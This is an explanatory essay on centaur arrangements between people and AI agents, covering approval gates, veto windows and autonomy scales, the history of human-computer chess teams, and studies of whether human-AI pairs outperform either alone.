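# Centaur arrangements for AI agents: suggestion, approval, veto and full autonomy

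## AI agents and the centaur metaphor

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, using a website or sending a message. In a centaur arrangement, an AI and a person share a task, and the person keeps a real say in what happens. The name comes from chess, where players in the late 1990s began to compete with help from computers. An AI agent in such an arrangement may only suggest actions for the person to take, may act once the person approves, or may announce an action and proceed unless the person objects in time. A fully autonomous agent goes beyond these three forms, since it needs no human input and no person can steer it.

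Many people claim that most agents in use fall between the extremes. Whether that is true depends partly on how many agents work under each arrangement and partly on what counts as a real part in deciding.

### One task, step by step

In an essay for VentureBeat, Sean Falconer starts with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Even a thermostat meets that definition. Falconer sets a stricter standard for present-day software, which must have a goal, a way of taking in information, a reasoning engine that works out what to do next (usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and tools for acting. He does not count a standard chatbot as an agent because it answers questions but has no overarching goal and no tools to pursue one.

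These parts run in a loop. Suppose a woman in Leeds asks an agent to get her to Lisbon for a meeting on the morning of 12 March and home the next day, for under £400.

1. Goal. The request goes to the language model along with a list of the tools it may use: a flight search, a hotel site, a payment card, her calendar, her email. This is the one point at which she always enters. Whatever she leaves out, such as her refusal to fly before seven, the agent has to guess.
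2. Plan. The model breaks the goal into steps: find a flight for the evening before, find a hotel near the meeting, pay, fill in the calendar, tell the host when she lands. If the product displays the plan, she can strike a step or add one.
3. Tool call. The model writes a request to one tool, for instance a search for flights on 11 March. A tool call is the smallest unit of action that anyone can approve, block or count. The product can stop here and wait for her yes. That is an approval gate, and silence means no.
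4. Result. The flight site returns nine fares, and the model takes them in as fresh information. If she happens to be watching, she can interrupt and rule out an airline.
5. Next step. The model compares what it has with what she wanted, then makes another call, changes the plan or stops. When it comes to paying, it might announce that it will buy the £212 ticket in ten minutes unless she objects. That is a veto window, and silence means yes. If the fare allows free cancellation for a day, she has a reversal window as well.

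A trip like this could take dozens of turns of the loop, so she could step in at far more points than she would want to. A failed search does no harm, but a mistake in the payment or the email to her host could. Whoever designs the product decides which calls wait for a person, which go through an automated check (software that reviews the call in her place) and which run without review. Depending on those choices, the same model with the same tools can leave her to do nearly all of the booking or almost none of it.

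### Who chose the moves

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes a match a year later in León, Spain, where he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each played with a machine as a partner, under the name "Advanced Chess". Each player had a PC running a chess program of his choice and could consult a database of a few million games. The program showed the consequences of any move he was considering, including replies he might have missed, which left him free to think about strategy. However, Kasparov says they had little time to consult the machines and the games were far from perfect.

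Kasparov drew 3–3 with Topalov when both could use computers, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He said the computer had removed his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but his explanation is sensible, since a tool that prevents blunders gives more help to the player who would have made more of them.

The German mathematician Ingo Althöfer had been doing something similar for years. *Computer-Aided Game Play and Computer Cheating* (Althöfer, 2018) describes his "3-Hirn" (three-brain) experiments of 1985 to 1997, in which two chess computers each proposed a move and a human made the final choice. In a later version, each computer listed several moves. Playing the human role himself, with two commercial programs, Althöfer beat the grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, where the pieces start in a scrambled order (Althöfer, 1998). In 2004,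 he and Timo Klaustermeyer introduced freestyle chess, in which a human captain could use any help, including other players, books and programs, within the time limit.

A June 2005 tournament on the server Playchess.com made the format famous. The chess supercomputer Hydra had two entries, running on 16 and 32 processors, and both were eliminated in the main section, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). An anonymous team called ZackS reached the final and beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of the players they knocked out were rated a thousand points higher. People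 suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

Their equipment was three ordinary computers, the weakest of them a 1.6 GHz Pentium. ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) gives their own account of how they used them. Candidate moves, usually three or fewer, came from their experience of similar positions or from agreement among the programs. Each man then explored different lines, and when one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of their two main programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew these programs well, including the kinds of position each one misjudged. In the only decisive game of the final, which they won, almost all the programs recommended a quiet pawn move at move 23. After some thought, Cramton and Stephen moved the queen instead, because they thought this would force Dobrov to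 misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre.

This account comes from the winners, though anyone can replay the moves. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament, with a final decided by a single game, is weak evidence for such a general rule, and later results from human-engine teams give less support to the value of the human partner.

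Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) gives the human less credit. In its account, the person mostly added no chess judgement but chose which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and a program has since taken over that job too. Althöfer's experiments fit this description by design. Cramton and Stephen fit it only partly, because they came up with some of the candidate moves themselves and their queen move went against nearly every program they had.

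On either account of centaur chess, a person made the final choice of each move after seeing the alternatives. The metaphor implies the same arrangement in other work, but it fits AI agents less well than people assume, because an agent with a payment card can make a purchase without a person's final decision. An approval gate restores that decision. A veto window restores it only partly, because the action goes ahead if the person is in a meeting and doesn't object in time.

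Writers used "centaur" for combinations of human and machine before the word was applied to chess. When Wilton (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, raised the word's history on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole replied with several earlier uses. In 1929 the novelist Booth Tarkington described the racing drivers and stunt pilots of his day as centaurs, "half-man, half-machine". Forty years later the columnist Max Lerner warned against a centaur that was half computer. The chess sense appears in an internet newsgroup in December 2001, and by 2003 ChessBase's site had a "Centaur Room" for people who wanted to play as a team with their computers. A 2015 magazine article credits Kasparov with coining the term, but Wilton could not confirm this, and the word does not appear in Kasparov's 2010 essay.

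### Three conditions

Away from the chessboard the idea needs a firmer definition. A division of work between a person and an AI is a centaur arrangement if it meets three conditions:

- Contribution: both parties add something, so that taking either away would change the result at least some of the time.
- Control: the person can change the outcome. She can refuse, amend or redirect an action before it takes effect, or undo it while undoing still works, and the price of doing so is not so high that nobody would pay it.
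- Knowledge: she knows enough to use that control. She can see what the agent proposes, she can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and she has the time to look.

All of these conditions come in degrees. Cramton and Stephen had complete control over their moves, but they admitted that they ran short of knowledge in very complex positions, which they didn't have time to work out. Control is the easiest condition to check from outside, since a product's settings usually show it. Knowledge is the hardest, because it depends on the person and the workload as well as on what the screen shows.

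Researchers who study office work use "centaur" more narrowly. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 244 consultants who used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the participants were junior staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They received invented interview notes and business data on a fictional company's three brands, and had to write its chief executive a memo recommending one for investment. The researchers scored each memo on whether it named the right brand and how persuasive it was, logged almost 5,000 exchanges with the model, and interviewed participants afterwards. Nobody told the consultants how to work with the AI. Candelon and colleagues sort them into three groups by who chose what to do and who worked out how to do it.

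| Group | Who selects what to do | Who works out how | Share of consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | Person | Person, with help on particular points | 14% |
| Cyborgs | Person | AI to a large extent, in constant exchange with the person | 60% |
| Self-automators | AI | AI | 27% |
| No one in the study | AI | Person | 0% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A centaur in this sense might ask the model how to calculate a market's growth rate, then do the calculation in Excel. A cyborg argued with the model at every stage, gave it personas, and had it check and redo its work. A self-automator pasted all the data into one or two prompts and passed on the result. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports in *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI* that 44% of the self-automators, about 29 people, changed nothing in the AI's output.

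The distinction between centaurs and cyborgs has changed. Eric Ma's website reproduces an account of an earlier study at BCG. In that account, centaurs did the work they were best at and handed other tasks to the AI, while cyborgs passed fragments back and forth with it, even starting a sentence for it to finish. Centaurs in the later study hand over much less.

Centaurs most often named the right brand. Cyborgs wrote memos about as persuasive as the centaurs', but the model's replies sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer, even when they had asked it to check its work. The comparison is only suggestive, because the consultants chose how to work, and careful people may have preferred to work as centaurs. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were diligent and knew they were being studied, and that many workplaces probably automate more than the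 27% seen here.

By the three conditions above, the cyborgs also count as partners in a centaur arrangement. They set the aim, could reject anything the AI produced, and usually knew enough to do so. Together with the centaurs, they make up roughly three-quarters of the sample. The self-automators are harder to classify because they had as much control as their colleagues but did not use it.

### The reverse centaur

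None of the consultants let the AI choose the task while deciding for themselves how to do it. Candelon and colleagues conclude that people who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it as well. But the consultants were free to use the AI as they liked, unlike many workers.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, writes about those workers in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*. He calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur, and a machine that uses a person as its assistant a reverse centaur. In his 2026 book, as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped, the reverse centaur is instead the person, someone "conscripted into acting as an assistant" to the machine. Doctorow says both terms come from automation theory, although *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs*, an earlier essay on his blog Pluralistic,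 explains the centaur by way of chess teams. The inverted form was in print by September 2021, when Spyridon Samothrakis, in a paper that Wilton quotes, gave an economic reason to expect it. Managing taxi drivers by algorithm is easier than building a self-driving car, so firms have a motive to automate the manager and keep the driver, at low pay.

Doctorow's main example is the freelance writer behind a summer reading list, distributed by Hearst in 2025, that recommended books a chatbot had invented. He was credited with nearly all of a 64-page supplement, which Doctorow estimates would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow thinks the writer's job was to be the "human in the loop", on a schedule too tight to do it well, and to take the blame. Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of Whisper, a speech transcription program, to search 30 hours of podcasts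 for a quotation he half remembered. He chose the tool himself and checked the result against the audio.

Doctorow distinguishes centaurs from reverse centaurs by who decides when and how to use the machine, which is close to the control condition but not the same. Someone who freely chooses to paste a chatbot's answer into a report, unread, is a centaur for Doctorow, who grants that centaurs may make poor choices, but she doesn't meet the knowledge condition above. An employee whose boss makes her use an agent, but who has the time and standing to reject what it proposes, meets all three conditions even though she didn't choose the tool. Doctorow is concerned with power at work, while the three conditions concern whether a person has any effect on what an agent does. His evidence is a set of vivid cases, which show that reverse centaurs exist but not how common they are.

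### Falconer's claim, a clerk and a courier

In a VentureBeat essay, Falconer extends the metaphor to agents in general. He borrows a ten-level scale of automation from aviation and says it suits the "centaur" systems now in use. He predicts that most AI agents will not be fully autonomous but will act as co-pilots that suggest actions, carry them out with approval, or act unless a human vetoes them within a set time. He works for Confluent, a software vendor, and gives no count of agents to support the forecast. The forecast is also partly advice, because he calls the centaur model the most effective and responsible way forward.

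It also contains two claims. The first is that most agents will stop short of full autonomy, the top of the scale, and the second is that they will suggest, ask, or leave time for a veto. The first can be true without the second. By Falconer's description, a computer at Level 9 informs the human only if it decides to, so an agent working like that is below the top of the scale but gives nobody a suggestion, a request or a chance to object. Usage data can provide some evidence of where agents sit, but it helps to check first whether a person who is formally in the loop has a part in the decision.

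Suppose an agent in an accounts department matches invoices to orders and proposes payments, each of which waits at an approval gate. A clerk rubber-stamps them, clicking "approve" on every one without opening it. He has formal control, because a "no" would stop the payment, but he doesn't know what he is approving. He also contributes nothing, since a script that clicked "approve" would send out exactly the same payments. On Falconer's list this would count as an agent that executes with approval, but in practice it is not a centaur arrangement. It is not full autonomy either, because the agent still waits for the click and the clerk could start checking the payments at any time.

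The cause of the clerk's behavior matters. If he has ten minutes for each invoice and has stopped bothering, he resembles the self-automators, and the fault is in his practice rather than the arrangement. If he has ten seconds, he is in the position of the summer-list writer, and a more conscientious clerk would do no better. The publisher's blurb for Doctorow's book, in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), describes a programmer in the same position, who must review impossible amounts of machine output. One review of the book, *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, mentions a junior associate whose main function is to absorb blame when the system fails.

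The approval record looks the same for these clerks as for a colleague who reads every invoice and finds nothing wrong. Candelon and colleagues make the same point about acceptance rates, which can be identical for someone who accepts the first draft and someone who accepts the tenth after a long argument. A better test would be to slip in a duplicate invoice and record who stops it.

In the courier's case, by contrast, an app picks his parcels, their order and his route, and sets a daily quota. He clearly contributes, since nothing gets delivered without him, and his knowledge may well be better than the app's: he can see that the street is closed, and he remembers that the customer at number 40 is never home before six. But he lacks control. *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Doctorow at length, describes an Amazon delivery driver surrounded by cameras that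 monitor his eyes and mouth, take points off for looking the wrong way, and report him if he misses his quota. He can depart from the plan, but he may be penalised for it. He has the role that the flight search had in the booking loop, carrying out the calls that the software issues.

If the depot let the driver reorder his stops, ignore a turn or leave a parcel for the next day without losing points, he would be a centaur with a navigation aid, even if the app on his phone stayed the same. Doctorow counts anyone who drives a car as a centaur.

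## When a person and an AI do better together than either alone

A driver who may reorder his stops has a real say in his route, but his parcels could still arrive later than if he had followed the app. A centaur arrangement gives a person influence over the result. Many people recommend it because they also expect the result to be better, as it seemed to be in the freestyle chess of 2005. Their argument has three premises:

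1. The person and the AI have different strengths, so each gets some things right that the other gets wrong.
2. When they disagree, the pair can tell whose judgement to use.
3. Working together costs less than it gains.

If all three hold, the pair should beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy. A lower standard, augmentation, requires only that the pair beat the person alone. A weak chess player who copies an engine's moves meets the lower standard because he plays far better than he would without it, but the pair isn't complementary because the engine would have done just as well without him.

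### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each judge whether 100 invoices are genuine. The person judges 80 correctly and the AI 90 (these figures are invented). If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72 invoices, only the AI is right on 18, only the person is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on 26 invoices, and each time the person decides whether to overrule the AI.

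| When the person overrules the AI | AI mistakes corrected (of 8) | Right answers spoiled (of 18) | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| In half of the disagreements, at random | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| In nine disagreements, chosen with some skill | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| In every disagreement | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Only when the AI is wrong | 8 | 0 | 98 |

The pair's score is 90, plus the mistakes she corrects, minus the right answers she changes to wrong ones. So she helps only if she is right more than half of the times she overrules the AI. This is hard because the AI is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, so if she overrules it every time, she will be right less than a third of the time. She needs some sign of which eight invoices the AI has misjudged, such as a supplier's letterhead she knows well.

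The person who overrules the AI at random scores 85, compared with 80 when she works alone and 90 for the AI alone. Researchers who compared her 85 only with her 80 would conclude that the partnership was a success.

The scores in the table also depend on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the AI's. If she misjudges every invoice that the AI misjudges, she can't correct any of its mistakes, and the pair can't score above 90. If she judges all ten of those invoices correctly, the pair could score 100 by choosing the right answer whenever the two disagree.

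Checking all 100 invoices at five minutes each also takes more than eight hours. The skilled checker adds three right answers in that time, so each one takes nearly three hours. That is worthwhile if a forged invoice costs £20,000, but not if the task is sorting newsletters.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The analysis covers 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64, which is augmentation, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to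 0.39), so they did not achieve complementarity.

Human-AI pairs did worse than the better party alone by 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain in creation tasks came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI does well, so the person and the AI have more work to divide between them.

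Who was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. When the person was stronger, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows both patterns, using the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help.

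Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Some arithmetic supports this. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right about roughly 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. On that assumption, both pairs had plenty to gain by combining their strengths, but only the bird-watchers could tell whose judgement to use. Researchers had hoped that showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, would help them choose. Neither made a significant difference across the 106 experiments.

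In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, much as with a co-pilot or an approval gate. Only three experiments split the task in advance and gave the person and the AI the parts each did best. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but three is too few to rely on.

Most of these experiments tested older systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. They took 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people without it, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Much more capable AI therefore did not close the gap. The gap looks wider than in the earlier analysis,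 but the two confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20.

This time, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task had better results by both standards. That fits the earlier hint, but the people who ran those experiments may have differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the task as an idea to test. Their method also calls for some caution, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

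### Programmers and their tools

Most of the evidence on longer, real work comes from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

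Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 2% to 39% longer. The developers were also experts working in large codebases they knew very well, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects.

The study is more informative about whether people can tell when to use an AI. The developers were free to ignore the tools on any task, so if they had known where AI would slow them down, being allowed to use it should hardly have slowed them down at all. Even after finishing, they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points.

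METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The design had also stopped working well. In the second trial, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

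People report much larger gains when asked directly. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, many of whom presumably knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Company records don't rely on people's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the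 average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

Some of that rise came from company-wide changes. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate fell to 1.46 times. They regard even this as an upper bound for the industry, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest.

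Meanwhile, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the load, it's hard to believe that every reviewer who approved without commenting had read every line, though some may have.

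The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. However, He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects that take time to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. The firm limited the effort spent on coordination partly by having people review less of the work. That may have been sensible, but it means some of the extra output came from reducing the human role.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear tendency. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by a person and an AI close without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 AI-related projects, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when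 the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active users of AI may account for most of the gap.

The gains were smaller when researchers counted finished software. A Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, described in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, found that developers with AI produced 30% more code. But reviewing and merging a pull request took 10.5 days instead of seven, and the amount of completed software did not rise by a statistically significant amount. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by MIT and Wharton researchers of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents that wrote code alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%.

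None of these software studies measured how an AI would have done the same work alone, so they can show augmentation at most. But they show that the time and effort of working together can offset much of the gain, even when the AI is good at its part.

### Chess after 2005

The record in chess is longer, and for some years after the amateurs' victory in 2005, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. That same year Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, used computer help to win two games and draw one against the supercomputer Hydra in a match that lasted months. In 2009 the Italian player Eros Riccio, also with computer help, beat a cluster of 55 computers owned by the team behind Rybka, then a leading engine.

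By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any large advantage for a centaur over an engine alone. In 2017 the engine Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament on the server Infinity Chess, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year he was still confident a centaur with the right operator could beat the strongest computers. One tournament can't settle whether he was right, but no result for human partners since has been as striking as the one in 2005.

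Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may usually consult engines, seems to support Kasparov. Riccio won 14 championships in a row on one server against opponents who could also use engines, so he must have contributed something that they did not. Part of his contribution was a library of opening moves that he had built himself before the game. His titles show that he was a better partner for an engine than his rivals were, but not that he played better than an engine would have alone, which complementarity requires.

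Draws also limit how much a person can add, because chess between two very strong sides tends to end in one. By 2015 Nickel was writing about the "draw problem" in correspondence play. If the engine's move is already enough to draw, a human who finds a slightly better move usually gains no points for it.

In the invoice example, suppose the AI improves to 99% accuracy while the person is still right 80% of the time. They then disagree on 206 of 1,000 invoices, and the person is right on eight of those. To improve on the AI's results, the person would have to correct those eight while leaving nearly all of the other 198 alone. Someone who helped when the AI was 90% accurate may now do best by accepting all its answers.

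### Is the centaur phase temporary?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects human-AI teams to lose their advantage in software, as they did in chess. Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering* quotes him as saying that 15 to 20 years ago, a human checking an AI's chess moves could beat a human or an AI playing alone, but that this is no longer true. He said software is now in its centaur phase, during which demand for engineers may even rise, but "the period may be very brief". Amodei has an interest in the prediction because his company sells coding agents, though he also sees models before the public does.

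Some evidence suggests that the phase could pass faster than it did in chess. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI's own research work probably explains most of the acceleration. The estimate measures how fast the models improve, not when programmers stop improving on the models' work, and the studies of code review suggest that the people around a model can change more slowly than the model does.

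The main reply to Amodei is that chess is an unusually bad guide to other work. Every player has the same goal, everything relevant is on the board, and losing a game creates no legal liability. In most other work, a person also supplies goals, local knowledge and accountability. Accuracy scores don't measure these contributions, because the test's designer has already decided what counts as correct.

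Local knowledge is the easiest of these to test. METR had four developers who maintain well-known open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the developers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, and METR adjusted for this. Some of the AI's changes broke a project's own standards, which the tests did not cover. Others didn't work, and a better model would fix those without human help. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the rejection rate may well be lower now.

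Goals are harder to hand over, because people often discover what they want only when they see a result. The traveller in Leeds may not mention that she refuses to fly before 7 a.m. until the agent shows her a 6 a.m. flight. But an agent can ask about such things at the start, or keep a record of earlier trips. Because the agent needs a goal from her, she has a strong reason to give it instructions, but a much weaker reason to approve every tool call.

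Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the pair with the person alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital may want a doctor to be accountable for a diagnosis even if the software is right more often. But making her accountable doesn't improve the diagnosis, and if she has no time to examine it, she is in the same position as the writer in Doctorow's example of the summer reading list.

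So even if Amodei is right that people will soon stop improving an agent's individual decisions, they could still have a part in the work, though a different one from the part Cramton and Stephen played when they compared candidate moves. A finance director might decide which suppliers the firm will deal with, set a limit on payments and answer to the auditors, while an agent judges every invoice. She would still have a real say only if she could notice that the agent was going wrong, and stop it, without opening the invoices herself.

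## How autonomy is measured

The finance director no longer approves individual payments, but she sets the limits and can stop the agent. The traveller in Leeds might approve every purchase. Researchers have built scales to rank such arrangements, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. The two that matter most for AI agents are a ten-level scale from 1978, which Falconer uses, and a five-role scale from 2025. They rank slightly different things, so an agent near the middle of one can be at either end of the other.

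### Ten levels

Falconer took the older scale from aviation, but it originated in research on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate these vehicles from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could work down there alone, so it was practical to give a computer parts of the job. One experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could run a stored routine to take a nut off a bolt. It turned the nut, pulled, and measured the resistance to check whether the nut had come free. If not, it turned again. The operator could take over by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, so neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the operator's job well.

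*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the usual wording of the levels, paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends a single option | Takes it or leaves it, and acts |
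| 5 | Recommends an option and carries it out after a yes | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless someone objects within a limited time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges that it should | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | None |

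At levels 2 to 4 the computer only suggests. If the flight search returns nine fares, the traveller sees all nine at level 2, perhaps three at level 3 and one at level 4. She buys the ticket herself at all three levels, but at levels 3 and 4 she doesn't see every option, and the software may have dropped the flight she would have picked.

Level 5 is an approval gate and level 6 is a veto window. Suppose an agent messages a user about buying a ticket, and she sleeps until the window closes. At level 5 the agent doesn't buy the ticket because she hasn't approved it, while at level 6 it does because she hasn't objected. The scale doesn't set the length of the window, so ten seconds and ten hours both count as level 6.

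From level 7 upwards she can't prevent the action. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what she learns about it. A report may still let her cancel the ticket or give the agent better instructions next time, but the scale doesn't account for undoing actions. Level 10 is full autonomy. Falconer's three forms of co-pilot (suggesting, acting on approval, acting unless vetoed) cover roughly levels 2 to 6.

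### Four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The ten levels above describe the third stage, and MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints them under the heading "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

Two accounts departments show why the division is useful. In one, an agent collects the invoices, matches them to orders and recommends which to pay, and a clerk makes the bank transfers. In the other, the clerk reads the invoices and decides which to pay, and the agent makes the transfers. The risks differ, although either job could be called half automated. In the first department, the clerk makes the final decision but depends on the agent for his information. If the agent misreads an invoice, the clerk may never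 see the original and so have no way to detect the mistake. In the second, the clerk has read the invoices himself, and the main danger is that the agent carries out his instruction wrongly.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user instead. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without the user's involvement, and they name each of their levels, L1 to L5, after the role that remains for her. (The user may also be another AI agent, though the examples here concern people.)

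They take one agent through all five levels without changing its model, tools or the computer it works on. The agent can operate a screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user also makes the same request each time, asking how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent follows what she does on the computer. When she opens a search engine, it suggests queries. She can ask it to summarize a report she is reading or find more literature on a concept she has highlighted. When she starts to plot data, it proposes the next lines of code. If the agent proposes an action she didn't request, it waits for her approval before acting.

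An L2 agent collaborates with its user. It drafts a plan, which she edits, and they divide the tasks. The agent reads and summarises reports while she works on the hypotheses and data analysis, and both put their findings in a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. If it starts to invent references, she can take over and finish its share of the work.

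At L3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant. For example, she tells it to put off any quantitative analysis until she has seen its research questions, and it rewrites the plan. It asks her which parts of the literature deserve more attention and has her check the references. She can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take over or edit its writing directly.

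At L4, she is an approver. She can specify in advance which actions need her permission, such as anything that involves a login screen. The agent then shows her its plan without asking for comments, and chooses its sources and datasets on its own. If an analysis tool needs an access key, the agent asks her for one, and if she doesn't have it, the agent does the analysis another way. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm that she wants a casual document with bullet points, whereas an L3 agent might have asked what sort of report she wanted.

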